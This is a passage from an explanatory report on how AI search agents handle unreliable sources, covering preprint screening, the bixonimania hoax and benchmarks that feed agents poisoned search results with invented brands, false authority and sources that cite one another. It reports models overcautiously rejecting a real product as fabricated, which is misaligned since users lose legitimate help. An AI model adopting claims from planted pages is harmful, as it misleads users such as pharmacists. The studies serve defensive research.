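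A hospital therefore can't apply the *f* from a general audit to every question. *f* will probably be low for a pair of old drugs, because regulators and journals fill most of the first page of results. For a new drug, the regulator may not have published anything about the combination yet, and a blog could be the only page that answers the pharmacist's question directly.

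## How unreliable preprints are as a source

When a drug is too new for regulators and journals to have covered it, the most informative page an agent finds may be a preprint. Most preprint servers are moderated, although people often call them "unmoderated". Screeners at the large servers reject some submissions but don't normally test the findings. This makes a preprint less reliable than a journal article, but how much less depends on how many errors peer review catches, which is easy to overestimate.

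### What screeners and peer reviewers check

arXiv is the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, with over 3 million articles. Its moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subject. They check that a submission is on topic and has the sections, references and neutral tone of a research paper. They can also decline work that seems unoriginal or insignificant, or that contains falsified or plagiarised material, so they consider more than its format. bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, also screen papers before posting them, as does Preprints.org, a server for all subjects that the publisher MDPI supports.

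| Question | arXiv's moderators | A journal's peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on topic, and does it look like research? | Yes | Yes, usually after an editor has checked |
| Is it new and worth publishing? | Briefly | In detail |
| Do the methods support the conclusions? | Not normally | Yes |
| Are the data genuine? | Only if something looks wrong | Only if something looks wrong |
| Do the authors have to answer criticism? | No, because moderators don't give feedback | Yes, usually by revising the paper |

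Peer reviewers work from the manuscript. They rarely repeat an experiment and often don't see the raw data. A reviewer of the preprint on patients over 75 might well object that 14 patients are too few to support advice on dose, but probably wouldn't notice a mistyped blood level.

A short calculation shows what this kind of filter can achieve. Let *π* be the share of submitted papers that are wrong on their main point, and suppose that a journal accepts a wrong paper with probability *a*₁ and a sound one with probability *a*₂. Among the papers it accepts,

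$$\text{odds of being wrong} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{a_1}{a_2}$$

Preprint screeners who can't tell wrong findings from sound ones accept both equally often, so a posted preprint is as likely to be wrong as a submitted one. Suppose that 30% of submissions are wrong and that a journal accepts 30% of the wrong papers and 60% of the sound ones (all made-up values). About 18% of its articles will then be wrong. But authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. If they all try up to three journals, which decide independently, 66% of the wrong papers and 94% of the sound ones eventually get published, and about 23% of the published articles are wrong. In this example, peer review reduces the share of papers that are wrong by less than a quarter.

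In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, Hahn cites research suggesting that publication decisions are surprisingly poor indicators of scientific quality. She was writing about arXiv's rejection of one of her own papers, so she has a stake in the argument. She would prefer to let authors publish first and have other researchers criticise the work publicly afterwards. An agent could make good use of such criticism, but most papers don't attract any.

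### An invented eye disease

The best-known recent failure of preprint screening let through papers on an invented disease. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up "bixonimania", a discolouration around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens, to test whether language models would filter out false medical information. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server (Preprints.org).

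The team made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university and its city are fictional. The funders included the Galactic Triad, and the authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section said the entire paper was made up and its 50 participants did not exist. Preprints.org received the second paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), on a Saturday and posted it the following Monday.

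| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | The first blog post appears |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat bixonimania as a real condition |
| April 26, 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| May 6, 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| November 27, 2024 | *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, publishes an article that cites the second preprint |
| March 30, 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
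| April 7, 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| April 10, 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light causes it. Some of these answers came after someone asked about bixonimania by name, and others after questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbot she was testing first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

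Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that preprints, which she calls "academia's sort of tabloids", carried so much weight with the models. But the dates don't fit that explanation very well. Preprints.org didn't post the second preprint until May, so it can't explain any answer from April. The first could explain only answers from the last five days of April, whereas the blog posts began appearing in mid-March. If the reported month is right, at least the earliest answers probably came from the blogs. Later answers could have come from the blogs, the preprints or both.

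The case also doesn't show whether the chatbots learned of the disease in training or found it by searching. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, particularly Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers train on. But developers usually take months to get new web text into a released model, so a blog post from March more likely reached the chatbots' April answers through a live search. She mentions both routes but describes no test to distinguish them. This matters for policy because a user could refuse a preprint that a chatbot finds by searching, or a site list could block it, but neither control can remove what the model learned about the disease in training.

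Perhaps most worryingly, a journal article cited the second preprint. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, described bixonimania in its discussion as an "emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light. The journal, Cureus, states that every manuscript goes through multiple rounds of rigorous review by editors and peer reviewers. Nobody removed the sentence, although the reference list gave the preprint's full title, which ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design".

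An automatic check for invented references wouldn't have helped either, because the reference was genuine and its web address worked, even though the disease was invented. For 16 months, an agent restricted to peer-reviewed journals could have read about bixonimania in *Cureus*, if its list included that journal. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the models more inclined to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe comparing their answers before and after the article appeared.

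The hoax shows that a paper whose authors openly declared it fictional could pass one server's screening, and that a citation to it could pass one journal's peer review. It is a single case, and its designers set out to get it published, so it can't show how often preprints are wrong.

### arXiv's stricter rules

arXiv has tightened its screening since October 2025, mainly because of the number of papers it receives. In 1991, its first year, it received about 10 submissions a month. In 2023 it received 208,493, or roughly 17,400 a month. The average is now 24,000, and recent months have often exceeded 30,000. arXiv has nearly 30 staff, so there are about 800 new submissions a month for each of them, and volunteers have to do most of the reading.

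The first change, which arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), applied to computer science. Anyone submitting a review article, which surveys earlier research, or a position paper, which argues for a view, must now show that a journal or conference has already accepted it after peer review. Moderators previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. arXiv's stated reason, quoted by 404 Media, was that it received hundreds of review articles every month and that language models had made them easy to produce on demand.

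Because of the rule, the date of a computer science survey on arXiv helps show whether it has been reviewed. A journal or conference should already have reviewed a survey posted in 2026, but one from 2024 may never have had a reviewer. Agents probably rely on surveys a lot, because a survey answers a broad question in one document. The rule doesn't apply to papers with new results, so a recent date doesn't show that anyone has reviewed an experiment.

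The second change requires first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Before January 21, 2026, someone with an email address from a reputable institution could submit a first paper without further checks. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the rule as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions. *Math Endorsement* describes one way to qualify automatically in mathematics, which requires both an institutional email address and a claim to a paper that a co-author has already submitted. These rules help establish that an author belongs to the research community, but an established author can still make mistakes, such as reporting the wrong dose.

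In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked what a language model wrote. Researchers can still use language models for drafting or analysis, according to The Next Web. Dietterich's examples of such evidence, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers. He argues that readers can't trust anything in a paper whose authors missed such things.

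arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the details to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. After a year, authors can ask for reinstatement. In a number of cases arXiv will then ask them for work that has passed peer review elsewhere, and it typically lifts this restriction after three such papers. Researchers on scientific integrity welcomed the ban, but Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports their concern that arXiv may not be able to police it at scale. Sigurðsson himself says that detection tools have a short useful life, because AI tools evolve and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

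He also described several cases in which people submitted a paper under the name of a large research collaboration without telling the collaboration. Some of these people had no connection to it. A pharmacist who trusts a preprint because a famous group is on the title page is therefore relying on a claim of authorship that a screener may not have verified.

The ban penalizes carelessness, which is only loosely related to error. A careful author can report a false result with perfect references, and a careless one could add an invented reference to a sound experiment, although Dietterich is probably right that such a paper deserves less trust. Singh (2025), in an essay for the research institute Data & Society, makes a related point about papers written by language models. Screeners used to be able to treat clear prose and a tidy structure as signs of effort, but a model can now produce both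 in seconds.

### Why a high rejection rate isn't reassuring

CERN Courier reports that arXiv's rejection rates have climbed and that the number of papers held for closer review has climbed even faster, but it gives no figures. *Wrap of 2025* (2025), from the smaller engineering server engrXiv, reports that the server now declines about half of all submissions. It attributes this to an influx of machine-written papers that are coherent enough to pass a casual glance.

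A server that declines half of all submissions can still post bad papers, and its rejection rate can rise while the quality of what it posts falls. Suppose a server receives 50 serious papers and 50 hollow ones, and its screeners accept every serious paper and catch 90% of the hollow ones. They reject 45% of submissions, and 5 of the 55 papers they post are hollow, or 9%. If the number of hollow submissions triples and the screeners remain just as accurate, they reject 68% of submissions, but 15 of the 65 papers they post are hollow, or 23%. To find out whether quality is rising or falling, a server would have to recheck a random sample of the papers it accepted.

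### What published versions can reveal

Another way to judge preprints is to compare them with their published versions. Reiter (2026) argues in *Please follow the rules for ARR ACL papers* that researchers should read and cite the published version when there is one, because it often includes improvements that peer reviewers required. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, similarly asks authors in its 2026 guidelines to check whether an arXiv paper they cite has a peer-reviewed version and, if so, to cite that instead. If peer review often changed the main conclusion, an agent that relied on preprints would often repeat claims that the researchers themselves had abandoned.

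However, a comparison of this kind covers only preprints that reached a journal. Let *s* be the share that did, *c* the share of those whose main conclusion turned out to need changing, and *b* the share of the unpublished ones that are wrong. The share of all preprints with a wrong conclusion is then

$$s\,c + (1-s)\,b$$

Suppose 70% of preprints are later published in journals (*s* = 0.7), 10% of those are wrong (*c* = 0.1), and 30% of the rest are wrong (*b* = 0.3). Someone who compared only the published preprints with their journal versions would conclude that 10% of preprints are wrong, but the true share would be 16%. An agent that reads a preprint seven months after it appeared can't know whether it will be published. A preprint that still has no journal version after several years more likely belongs to the weaker group, though some authors don't publish because they change jobs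 or lose interest.

A changed conclusion is also an imperfect measure of error. Reviewers can insist that authors soften a claim that was right, and both versions can share the same mistake. Counting changed conclusions could miss the kind of correction that matters most to the pharmacist. If the preprint reports that the blood level of drug A doubled and the journal version reports that it rose by half, both conclude that the drugs interact, so someone comparing them would record no change. But the right dose might be different.

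### After a withdrawal or a retraction

Servers and journals can also correct the record after publication. A server withdraws a preprint, while a journal retracts an article. What an agent then finds depends on the server:

| Server | What happens to a withdrawn preprint |
|---|---|
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | The page is marked as withdrawn and the original stays available in the paper's history. If the authors post a corrected version, the paper's permanent address leads to it. |
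| Preprints.org | The title, the authors and a withdrawal statement stay online, but the text is taken down. |
| arXiv | The paper stays in the permanent record. arXiv can withdraw papers that break its rules, or note a concern in the comments field. |

bioRxiv and medRxiv keep the original to preserve the scientific record, as bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) explains. An agent that opens the preprint's main page will see that it has been withdrawn, but one that works from a stored copy may not. Preprints.org avoids part of this problem by removing the text. But an author there can't withdraw a posted paper alone. According to *Withdrawing Your Preprint*, only editors and members of the advisory board can do so formally.

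The reason for a preprint's withdrawal can matter as much as the withdrawal itself. In March 2025, the server Research Square carried a notice that a medical preprint's authors had withdrawn it because they no longer stood by its findings. Eleven months later, the server changed the reason to an unresolved authorship dispute. It also warned readers that the journal had published an "expression of concern" about its own version of the paper, a formal notice that an article may have a problem. An agent that read only the first notice would have reported that the authors had disowned their results, and would have missed both the authorship dispute and the need for caution about the journal version.

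If a journal retracts an article, the preprint of the same study may also stay online without a warning, and an agent could present it as an independent source. In *Downstream Retraction of Preprinted Research in the Life and Medical Sciences*, Avissar-Whiting examined this problem for Research Square, bioRxiv and medRxiv, which all routinely link preprints to their journal versions. She notes that retractions in these fields have risen over the past decade while researchers have posted more than ten times as many preprints, so the number of retracted articles with preprints is likely to grow. Peer review doesn't protect an agent from this, because someone has to report the retraction to the preprint server and the agent has to check for it.

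Several AI systems began to correct their answers about bixonimania after *Nature* reported the hoax, but this is little evidence of whether they notice ordinary retractions. *Cureus* had retracted its article only eight days before *Nature*'s report, and the news coverage gave search engines many pages explaining that the disease was fake. A retracted paper on two drugs would probably get a notice on the journal's website and no news coverage.

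### The case for reading preprints anyway

The strongest reason to read preprints is speed. Preprints.org posted *Newborn with Hypoglossia and Micrognathia with Situs Inversus Totalis* (2025), a medical case report, two days after submission, while a journal can take months. In an article about arXiv's growth to two million papers, Scientific American described preprints as invaluable for speeding up biomedical research during the coronavirus pandemic. Doctors then had to make decisions before any journal could finish reviewing the evidence, so a fast, imperfect report was often better than nothing.

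Preprints are also free to read. An agent can open the full text of a preprint but may see only the abstract of the journal version, which could omit an important caveat about dose that appears in the methods section. An agent that reads the entire preprint might therefore answer more accurately than one that relies on the abstract of the reviewed article, provided that peer review didn't change much.

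Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have long used arXiv as their main channel for circulating new work, so an agent that ignored preprints would miss much of the latest research in these fields. A pharmacist has good alternatives to preprints, because medicine has regulators, large journals and a long tradition of reviewing evidence before acting on it. A hospital could sensibly let its agent treat preprints as background, while a computer science department lets its agent rely on them.

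Stricter screening could also keep out good papers. The same *Scientific American* article reports complaints, made before the recent changes, that arXiv's moderation lacked transparency and led to unfair rejections. An outsider with a sound result may now struggle to find an endorser. If screeners turn away more good papers, an agent can conclude less from a paper's absence.

### What an agent should tell the user about a preprint

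Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from dedicated academic search tools. He concludes that these tools almost never invent a source, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code rather than the language model. They can still cite a real paper for a claim that it doesn't support, and they repeat mistakes from the index they search. They could also use code to report a preprint's status, since preprint servers publish most of that information in a form that software can read.

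If the pharmacist's agent relied on the preprint about patients over 75, it might add notes like these:

| Signal | Note to the pharmacist |
|---|---|
| Version | "This answer uses version 2, from June 2026. Version 1 gave a larger increase in the blood level." |
| Later publication | "A journal has published this study, but I could read only the preprint." |
| Withdrawal or retraction | "I found no withdrawal or retraction notice for either version as of today." |
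| Replication | "No other group has reported a measurement in this age group. Two later papers cite the finding but didn't test it." |

Authors can replace a preprint whenever they find a mistake, and some servers screen the new version less closely than the first. So the agent should name the version it read and check for a newer one when it writes the answer, even if it already has a copy.

An agent can easily misreport a preprint's review status once the study has also appeared in a journal. The page for the case report about the newborn has notices near the top that this version is not peer-reviewed and that a peer-reviewed article also exists. An agent that picked up only the first notice would make the study look weaker than it is, while one that picked up only the second might describe the preprint itself as peer-reviewed. The safest course is to open the journal version, compare the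 numbers that the answer depends on, and tell the user if they differ.

If a paper has been withdrawn or retracted, the agent should give the date and the reason, since an authorship dispute and fabricated data call for very different reactions. The agent should give little weight to the mere fact that a paper has not been withdrawn, because the bixonimania preprint was not withdrawn for almost two years.

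Replication is the most valuable of these signals and the hardest to automate, because a paper that cites a finding can look like one that confirms it. Banchhor and colleagues cited the bixonimania preprint and found in their own data that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time in front of screens, averaging 3.1 hours in mild cases, 5.3 in moderate ones and 6.6 in severe ones. An agent could take this as independent support for a disease caused by blue light. But the study measured screen time rather than blue light, had no control group, and didn't test whether bixonimania exists. To report a replication, an agent would have to establish that a different group had collected new data on the same question, which usually means reading the second paper's methods rather than its reference list.

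## What models do with unreliable text once they have retrieved it

The chance that an agent adopts a false claim it has retrieved is the second factor in the chain from a false page to a misled user. It is also the *a* that was given a made-up value of 0.4 in the comparison between a closed list and an open search. Audits of real answers can't measure it well, because auditors rarely know everything the model read. Researchers therefore create search results that mix false pages with real ones, and check what the agent writes.

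The reported rates at which models adopt a false claim range from 0% to 98%. The rate depends partly on the model, but also on how well supported the claim looks and how easily the agent can find the truth elsewhere.

### The SearchGEO test

The most informative of these tests is SearchGEO, which Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They wrote 44 questions that call for a recommendation, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. A question might ask about a dietary supplement or a password manager. For each question they invented a brand and prepared pages promoting it. When the agent searches, it receives ten saved Google results, with misleading pages replacing one or three of them. It can then search again, and queries that stray from the original topic return ordinary live results. A judge model decides whether the final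 answer recommends the invented brand.

Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with clean results and six times with different kinds of manipulation. Each model therefore had 308 cases, of which 264 were manipulated. No model recommended an invented brand in any clean run, so the misleading pages must have caused the recommendations of invented brands in the other runs.

| Model | All manipulated cases | One falsely authoritative source | Several apparently independent sources | Sources citing one another |
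|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
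| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The average of 13.4% understates how susceptible the models were to believable pages, because half of the manipulated cases relied on technical tricks that rarely worked, with average adoption between 0.3% and 2.4%. Across the three kinds of page in the table, adoption averages about 25%, and about 55% for Gemini 3 Flash. A page containing a blogger's sincere mistake about two drugs is closer to these three kinds, since nothing about it is technically unusual.

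Cheaper models generally did worse than more expensive ones from the same company. Claude Haiku adopted the false claim in 33 cases and Claude Sonnet in none, and DeepSeek's Flash model did so about twice as often as its Pro model. Chen and colleagues worry that users who pay less could get a less safe model without noticing. A hospital that moves its agent to a cheaper model may also have to tighten its list of sites.

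Claude Sonnet had no failures in 264 cases, but its true adoption rate may be above zero. If the cases were independent, a rate of up to about 1.1% would be consistent with that result. The same 44 questions recur, so the cases aren't independent and the true rate could be somewhat higher.

Adoption also varied by subject, averaging about 5% for finance, 7% for health, 19% for law and 22% for consumer technology across all models and all six kinds of manipulation. Perhaps models learn a lot of settled medical and financial advice in training, whereas an unfamiliar password manager could well be real. The low rate for health is fairly good news for the pharmacist, although recommending a supplement is a different task from judging whether two drugs interact.

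### Misled answers that don't look misled

An answer can move towards a false claim without endorsing it. Chen and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing each answer with the same model's answer to clean results. The answer still moved by at least 0.3 in 15% of the cases where sources that cited one another did not produce a recommendation. Claude Sonnet's answers moved that far in 8 of its 264 cases. The pharmacist, for example, might get an answer that never calls the two drugs safe together but leaves out the advice to lower the dose.

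Models also overrated their own misled answers. On the consumer technology questions, they gave these answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1. A separate judge model, which didn't know whether anyone had manipulated the results, gave them 0.30. When the manipulation failed to mislead a model, the two scores differed by only 0.05. So asking an agent to review its own draft will probably not do much to stop it from repeating the blog's claim.

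These figures apply only after the bad page has been found, because Chen and colleagues made sure the first search returned it. If only 5% of searches returned such a page, an adoption rate of 13.4% would put the invented brand in about 0.7% of answers. The pages were also more persuasive than most honest mistakes, since the researchers wrote them to match the quality of real results and checked them by hand. GPT-5.4-mini was both the judge and one of the models tested, which could have favoured it, but Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all its verdicts in a sample.

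### Agreement and repetition

Apparent agreement between sources had a strong effect. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash misleading pages from one, two and three apparently independent sources, adoption rose from 39% to 55% to 77%. Showing the same authoritative-looking source two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the pages in the results.

This is the mistake in the earlier example of the five bloggers, and it shows a weakness in one of the suggested rules for when to consult the pharmacist. An agent that asks only when a dose claim rests on a single unreviewed source would not consult the pharmacist when three unreviewed sources agree, which is when Gemini 3 Flash was most likely to be wrong. A better rule would be to ask whenever no primary source, such as a regulator or a clinical study, supports the claim.

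In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) got a different result on repetition. They tested 13 openly available models from older families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, place or product that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. Each table named an invented source. Since the models couldn't have learned the right answer in training, any change in their preference had to come from the sources.

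The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media accounts. Then Schuster and colleagues gave the social media account's version more support in three ways and measured how far the models' preferences shifted:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same account's table appears twice | 30.0 |
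| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 |

Repetition alone made the models prefer the social media account to the government agency. A second source supporting the claim had little effect unless the text was also repeated. In SearchGEO, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash was unaffected by repetition but responded to additional sources.

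Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two equally plausible values and measured the probability of each answer, so even a small effect of repetition was visible. A SearchGEO agent wrote a free answer from ten results, most of them genuine, and a small effect might not have changed its recommendation. The repeated source in SearchGEO also looked authoritative from the start, so a second copy may have added little. Gemini 3 Flash is also a newer model, and developers may have reduced this fault. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, so it isn't clear which explanation is right. SearchGEO is closer to what the pharmacist's agent does, but its result on repetition comes from one model.

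Both experiments did find that models adopted a claim much more often when it appeared on several sites under different names, which is the case that matters most on the web. The false claim about a Google update that never happened spread this way.

The last row of the table suggests that extra copies might lose most of their influence if software recognised them and showed the passage once, with all its publishers listed above it. Schuster and colleagues caution that finding duplicates is much harder in a real collection than in their test. They also retrained one small model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this removed 79% of the repetition effect and kept most of the model's original preference for better sources.

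### Whether models favour reliable sites

Preferring a government agency to an anonymous account is fairly easy because the name shows what kind of source it is, but telling a good news site from a bad one requires knowledge of the site itself. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news sites that differed in reliability and popularity.

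Researchers asked models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. They then told the model that a named site had given a different figure, between a third of and three times the true value, and asked for its answer again. A discerning model should change its answer more when the site is more reliable, but the 13 models tested hardly did so across nearly 670,000 trials. When the researchers compared a more reliable site with a less reliable one on the same question, the models made the larger change for the more reliable site only 51–52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

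A site's popularity had more influence than its reliability, but neither had much. The correlation with the size of the change was 0.07 for popularity and 0.03 for reliability, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Larger and newer models were better at recognising wrong numbers. When GPT-5's first answer was correct, it kept that answer 92% of the time after seeing a false one, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-5 was no better than older models at distinguishing sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model judge whether a claim is plausible, while judging a site requires facts about it that the model may not have learned in training.

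Failure to recognize unreliable sites explains only part of the problem. When a prompt told models to rate each site before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores, so they could partly distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. Yet the changes in their answers had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings. They gave too much weight to claims from some sites they had rated as unreliable. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a similar gap in research agents. Several models had classified a set of passages as misleading when asked to check them, but agents still adopted false conclusions from such passages in their reports.

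The test has limits. Its newest model, GPT-5, is more than a year old, and the models read a sentence attributing a figure to a site instead of finding the page themselves. Two small models did no better when the claim appeared as a search snippet. A news site's general rating may be a poor guide to how well it reports school statistics. The older models in *Whose Facts Win?* ranked government sources above individuals, so the pharmacist's agent may find it easier to rank a regulator above a blog, but it would probably have more trouble ranking two unfamiliar health sites.

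Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models made the best use of outside claims in subjects where their own first answers were most accurate. This is a problem for anyone who relies on retrieval to fill gaps in a model's knowledge. An agent will handle a false page about two old drugs better than one about a drug released last spring, even though the new drug is the one it most needs to look up.

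### When the truth takes work to find

In SearchGEO, most of the results were genuine, and a good answer was usually there to be read. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests a harder situation, in which an agent has to piece the true answer together from several records while one false document states a wrong answer outright. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and also delivered all its March shipments on time. The agent can work this out from certificate dates and delivery logs, but an article in a trade publication simply names the wrong supplier. Each of the 100 tasks was run with and without the false document:

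| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Tasks solved without it that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash adopted false claims in 25.8% of the manipulated SearchGEO cases, but gave the false answer in 72.6% of the DRNoise tasks it could otherwise solve. A hospital therefore can't look up a single adoption rate for a model. The suppliers in DRNoise are probably unknown to the models, so training gives them no reason to doubt the article. The agents also tended to search less when they adopted the false answer, although some had already retrieved a record that disproved it.

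The pharmacist's question about a 78-year-old patient could easily have this form. The right dose might follow from a table of kidney function on the regulator's page and a figure in a study's supplement, while a blog gives a number in its first line. Most questions are easier than this. In DRNoise, by design, no genuine document states the answer directly, so the test shows what can happen on hard questions and probably overstates the risk on ordinary ones.

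Accurate pages can also mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate pages that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was asked. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. An agent could make the same mistake by giving the correct dose for adults under 65 when asked about an older patient. A list of permitted sites wouldn't prevent this, because the page may come from the regulator itself.

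The newest of these tests, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), gave ten agents 120 shopping questions and recorded each step from the moment an agent encountered a false claim. The researchers presented the same false claim about an invented brand first as a bare assertion, then within an ordinary guide or review, and finally with what looked like supporting evidence. Agents became worse at recognising the misleading evidence as its apparent support grew. The paper also cites a television investigation from March in which several chatbots recommended a fitness tracker that didn't exist.

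The study by Bi and colleagues supports one of SearchGEO's main findings and removes a possible objection to it. SearchGEO's cases with several sources also had three misleading pages instead of one, so the extra pages could explain some of the increase. Bi and colleagues kept the number of misleading pages in the collection constant and still found that better-supported false claims were harder to recognise as false. They also found that agents resisted false claims better when they searched and opened pages themselves than when they received all the text at once.

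No published adoption tests seem to cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 yet. These models may well do better than those already tested, but the existing results are a poor guide to how much better. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3.5 Flash did only slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash, a much smaller difference than the gap between developers.

### General caution and specific warnings

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. Chen and colleagues gave three models a prompt that ranked types of evidence and told them to look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. Adoption of false claims fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. These are useful reductions for one paragraph of text, but all three models still adopted many false claims. This may be partly because several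 pages that only look independent can seem to satisfy the instruction.

Prompts to verify claims reduced the errors in *DRNOISE* but did not eliminate them. Bi and colleagues found that a cautionary prompt made agents check claims more often, but agents that had already treated the invented brand as a candidate rarely dropped it after checking. This gives developers a reason to make agents check a source before drafting an answer around it.

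The software around a model also affects how often it adopts false claims, and the effect can be hard to predict. When Chen and colleagues ran the three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on its standard settings, DeepSeek and MiniMax adopted fewer false claims. Gemini 3 Flash adopted slightly more overall, and its adoption of claims from a single falsely authoritative source rose by 31.8 percentage points. A hospital should therefore test the complete product it intends to use, because results for the model alone could mislead.

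Specific information about a page worked much better than general caution. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave 19 models 60 simulated cases in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked them whether to include it in a summary for the user. Without help, the models included 61.7% to 98.3% of the documents. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90% to 45% when it was given a fact-check of the claim, to 25% with a warning about the source, and to 6.7% with both. The source warning reduced the rate more than the fact-check for every model, and with both, no model included more than 31.7%.

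This result strengthens the case for giving provenance to the model as well as to the user. If the application looked up a preprint's review status and placed "withdrawn in April" beside its text, the model would probably give the paper much less weight. But Schlichtkrull gave the models correct, ready-made warnings. There may be no such warning about an obscure blog, and an agent that searches for one could find more unreliable text. The experiment also used models from 2025 and earlier.

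### Models that reject too much

An agent that trusted nothing it retrieved would have an adoption rate of zero, but it would be useless for recent information. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in their most resistant model. In a separate test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend an OpenClaw add-on for tasks such as booking travel.

With clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of ten cases. In eight of them, it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe, although OpenClaw is a real product. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer in all ten. With misleading results, Claude rejected the invented add-on every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it every time, even though it had adopted only 0.8% of the false claims in the main test.

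Claude's false rejections may be a narrow problem. It made none in three cases with another agent program or in eight with ordinary developer tools. In milder versions of four OpenClaw tasks, where the add-on would only read information, Claude stopped rejecting the product but still gave no useful answer in three. GPT's problem of accepting invented add-ons was broader. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 across three products, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

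*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues against any fixed rule for resolving conflicts between retrieved text and what a model learned in training. A model that always follows the retrieved text will repeat a forum joke as fact, while one that always trusts its training will ignore correct pages, including those on obscure subjects, where its training is least reliable. The better choice depends on which source is more likely to be right about the particular question, as it did with the preprint on patients over 75.

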